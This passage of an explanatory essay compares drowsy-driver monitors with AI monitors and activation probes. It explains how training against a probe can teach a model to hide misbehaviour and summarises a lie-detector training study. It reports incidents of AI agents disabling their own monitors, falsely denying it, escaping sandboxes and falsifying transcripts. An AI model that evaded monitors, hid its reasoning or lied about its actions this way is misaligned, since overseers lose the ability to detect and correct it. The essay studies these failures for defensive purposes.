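A driver who wants to be left alone can learn a monitor's timing and change their behaviour, but an alarm threshold of 12% does not change how much a sleepy person's eyelids droop. Researchers can therefore test a drowsiness measure on one group and expect it to work in much the same way a year later, as long as the device and conditions stay similar. A test of an attention check may be out of date within weeks, as the 14 Tesla drivers showed. The same distinction matters for AI monitors, including those that agents have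 weakened, because a model may also be rewarded for passing the check.

Both problems can still occur in the same person. An officer who is awake at midnight may switch off an alarm because it is annoying, then fall asleep at five with no protection. Better drowsiness detection cannot help once the alarm is off. The designer has to prevent the officer from switching it off or make sure somebody else finds out.

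### What designers tried

One answer is to lock the alarm's settings. The 2002 standard lets only the master control the watch alarm, so a tired officer should not be able to switch it off. But this is little use when the master is the one who needs monitoring. When the Ruyter ran aground off Northern Ireland in 2017, the master was on watch, and MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Ruyter* (2018) found that he had left the bridge unattended with the alarm off. A lock also cannot ensure that the alarm is set up properly. In a case investigated by TAIIB, Latvia's transport accident investigators, a chief mate fell asleep with the watch alarm in use, but it seemed not to have worked or not to have been set correctly.

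Records make evasion easier to discover if the monitored person does not write them. A handwritten logbook entry on the BBC Marmara was false. Tesla's software counts a driver's warnings automatically, and NHTSA asked the company for the date of every strike and suspension for each car. Those records could show whether drivers behave better after a suspension, but neither Tesla nor NHTSA seems to have published them.

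The best evidence on taking the feature away comes from the Tesla volunteers, but there is little of it. Drivers lost Autopilot for the rest of a trip 16 times, nine in the first week and one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the penalty deters misuse. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases, so the decline may mostly reflect that person's behavior. The same driver tried to turn Autopilot back on after three of the 12, once within two seconds. This suggests that some drivers do not understand the penalty or do not notice the message.

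Better reminders have not clearly worked on their own either. In a related IIHS study, 29 people each drove a Volvo with a similar system for four weeks. The group whose cars had updated attention reminders was distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers could not say whether the software caused the differences between the groups, partly because they had also changed how they recruited drivers.

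Penalties have another drawback when the driver is sleepy. A distracted driver who loses Autopilot can put the phone down and steer, but a drowsy one has to drive home without the assistance that was keeping the car in its lane, and the threat of a suspension next week won't keep them awake. Since a torque sensor can't distinguish a drowsy driver from a distracted one, the immediate response has to be safe for both, and any suspension can wait until the car has stopped. Mueller and colleagues note that most such systems keep steering within the lane while they slow an unresponsive driver's car.

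## When training or the model itself works against the monitor

Drivers can learn within weeks to satisfy a steering-wheel check, but practice doesn't keep their eyelids open once they fall asleep. The link between a model's internal states and its activations is less fixed than the link between sleep and closed eyelids, because training changes activations. A developer can therefore make a probe useless without intending to.

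### Where the pressure comes from

Adversarial pressure is any process, deliberate or not, that favours behaviour the monitor fails to flag. AI monitors face it from users, training and the monitored model.

Users who want a forbidden answer can reword a refused request and try again. Like the drivers who gave Autopilot a false sign of attention, they want a machine to keep doing what a safeguard is meant to stop. Rewording a request doesn't change the model's weights, and the company can add any successful attempts to the probe's training data.

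Training works against a monitor when the developer rewards whatever the monitor does not flag. Driving has no close counterpart. The nearest would be a freight company that dismissed every driver who set off a drowsiness alert. It would keep the drivers who slept well, but also those whose sunglasses blocked the camera. But dismissal only selects among drivers, while training changes the model itself in many small steps, each of which can make an alarm a little less likely.

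A model that knows it is being monitored may also act on that knowledge, for example by behaving better during a test or by switching the monitor off. This problem does have a human counterpart, since ships' crews switched off their watch alarms.

### Ninety alarms, then none

Suppose an AI agent does 10,000 test tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. A probe flags 90 of those 100 and raises no false alarms. The developer then trains the agent against the probe's flags. After training, the agent stops misbehaving in 72 of the 90 flagged tasks. It still misbehaves in the other 18, but the probe no longer detects it.

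| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 100 | 28 |
| Flagged | 90 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 28 |
| Probe's sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Share of unflagged episodes that are bad | 0.10% | 0.28% |

Misbehaviour has fallen by 72%, but the alarm count has fallen from 90 to zero because the probe misses all 28 remaining bad episodes. If the probe still had its old sensitivity, the chance of this would be 0.1²⁸, so a developer who assumes the sensitivity hasn't changed would have every reason to think the problem is solved.

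Whether the training was worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If nobody acted on the alarms, the training cut the number of harmful episodes that got through from 100 to 28. But if software blocked every flagged episode, the training raised that number from 10 to 28, so the company is less safe even though the model behaves better. Good behaviour might also spread to the 10 episodes that the probe had always missed, but even if the training eliminated all of those, 18 would still get through.

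The last row of the table shows that the probe lost its value as evidence. Before the training, 1% of all episodes were bad but only 0.1% of the unflagged ones were, so a missing alarm was reassuring. Afterwards, the rate is 0.28% both for all episodes and for the unflagged ones. A missing alarm no longer indicates that an episode is less likely to be bad, because the training has removed everything that would have caused an alarm. Dinges and colleagues applied the same logic in 1998 when they required suppliers who had adjusted their algorithms to the lapse data to pass a new test.

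A second monitor that the developer keeps out of training can expose the problem. If it detects 80% of bad episodes, it would flag 80 of the 100 before training and, provided it detects the remaining 28 at the same rate, about 22 afterwards. Its count would fall by roughly the true 72%, and the developer could read the 22 flagged episodes to find out what the first probe is missing.

This works only if the second monitor doesn't miss the same things as the first, as two linear probes trained on the same conversations might. The second monitor also becomes less independent as the developer uses it to choose between models. If the developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms from the second monitor, that choice favours versions whose problems the monitor can't detect, though much more weakly than training directly against it would. The developer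 eventually needs evidence that doesn't come from a monitor, such as whether the agent deleted the files.

### When training with a lie detector produced honesty

Training against a probe does not always teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, looked for the conditions that determine whether it does. They used about 65,000 invented conversations in which someone asks the model about facts it has been given. For instance, a finance chief might ask about an app that recommended unsuitable content to children. Each conversation comes with one truthful reply and one that contradicts the facts. This makes deception much easier to label, since anyone can compare the reply with the facts.

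Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the conversations to detect lies. They used it to label the rest as a careless reviewer might, preferring a pleasing lie to the truth unless the probe detected the lie. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful reply 1 point and a detected lie −1. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the replies that such a reviewer would prefer.

A rough calculation shows when lying should pay. If the detector's sensitivity is s, the average reward for a lie is

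2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if s is below one third. Yet with one common training method, GRPO, over 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive once the sensitivity fell below roughly 70% to 75%. The calculation assumes that the model's lies are a random sample of all lies. Under GRPO, the model tries several replies to each question, and training reinforces the ones with the highest scores, so it can settle on the kinds of lie that the detector misses.

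The same method produced mostly honest models when the detector was more sensitive. The share of deceptive replies was 93% when the detector caught 57% of lies and 8% when it caught 95%. Another method, DPO, which uses a fixed set of replies instead of letting the model try new ones, kept deception below 25% at realistic sensitivities. Cundy and Gleave also varied a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of replies as undetected lies.

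The detector caught about 91% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 68% at 0.1%. A developer who raises the threshold to give reviewers fewer false alarms could therefore cause training to produce hidden lies instead of honesty. A missed lie is more serious during training than when a probe only monitors a finished model, where it is a single failure, because training rewards the lie and makes similar ones more likely.

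The deceptive models' replies mostly scored just below the alarm threshold, but many still scored well above truthful ones, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. A developer might have noticed this by looking at the whole range of scores, but not from the alarm count alone.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training on fixed replies, a strong penalty for departing from the original model, and a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. They tested only one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and used a formula in place of human reviewers. They are unsure whether the results would hold for much larger models. Lie detectors tend to work better on larger models, but those models probably also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. A more accurate reward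 model generally led to more deception, which is a reason to worry about stronger training methods.

Other evidence, cited by Cundy and Gleave, is mixed. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe to help choose among a model's answers, which reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning contained plans to cheat, and found that the reasoning changed in ways that avoided the penalty. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests that lie detectors might one day help to make models honest as well as to monitor them, but concedes that the research "is not there yet".

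### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch them misbehaving. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes the agents' tasks as routine coding. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

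ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's "benign" explanation that the agents might only have been too persistent in carrying out their instructions. OpenAI could not rule out a tendency to evade monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

The benign explanation fits the first case fairly well, since an agent told to send no messages might have counted the alerts as messages. The false denial in the second case is harder to explain that way. The agent could have lied, but an agent that copies a large amount of code may also not notice what it left out, and we can't tell which happened from its statement alone. OpenAI could learn more by rerunning the first agent from the same point without the ban on chat messages. If the agent then left the alerts on, the instruction was probably the cause.

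OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which points to a weakness in how the company set up its agents, whatever their reasons. As with the alarm on a ship's bridge, the remedy is much the same whether the cause is innocent or sinister. The agent should not have permission to change its own monitor, and a separate system should alert someone when the monitor stops reporting. Activation probes need this protection too. It helps that a probe usually runs alongside the model, outside the project an agent is editing. But agents now write much of AI companies' own software, which could include the code that runs the probe.

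### What the UK institute measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, calls an AI system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it when it does something undesirable. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI might become harder. The institute followed this up with test results in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

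These results are about monitors that use an agent's actions and its visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working on a problem. They do not show that activation probes are getting worse.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has nothing to examine when a model solves a problem this way. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

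In another test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what an agent can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

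The models often seemed to take account of being watched. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Shorter reasoning gives the monitor less to examine, though it does not prove bad intent. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence about a model that suspects it is being tested.

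A model can become harder to monitor even if nobody trains it against the monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better general training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned that this kind of monitoring might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

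AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. In its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it treats oversight as all the more important because developers cannot yet guarantee how their models will behave. The decline of visible reasoning makes probes more valuable because they don't depend on text, but it also deprives researchers of written plans, one of their best sources of labels for deception.

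### Are activations harder to disguise than text?

Some researchers expect probes to hold up better than text monitors when training or the model itself works against them. A model can tailor its text to a reader, but it needs its activations to do the task. FAR.AI's article adds that a model's misleading arguments can sway a text monitor, whereas a linear probe only multiplies and adds. It mentions early results that suggest "promising robustness under adversarial pressure".

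*Activation Monitoring* offers more direct evidence. It found that probes were more robust to adversarial pressure than text classifiers, however much access the attacker had. The two kinds of monitor also made different mistakes, which supports using them together.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why a second source of evidence would be welcome. Agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) notes that the outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents. The investigators found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations. Henry concludes that the model's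 internal state went unread, which doesn't mean it was unreadable. But he also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who say that most existing methods struggle with large models on long tasks. OpenAI says that its monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The case is a reason to try probes, but it doesn't show that one would have worked.

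A monitor that withstands users may still fail under training, because training can change how the model represents a lie, while a user can change only the input. Cundy and Gleave's experiments do not settle whether this happens, because they scored the trained models' replies using the original model's activations. The trained models had found lies that those activations did not reveal. Testing whether a model can learn to disguise its own activations would require training it against a probe that reads those activations as they change, with known facts and a second monitor held out of training.

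Using a probe and a text monitor together helps most when neither is used in training. If each misses 20% of bad episodes and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad episodes get past both. If the developer then trains the model against both monitors, that 4% goes unpunished.
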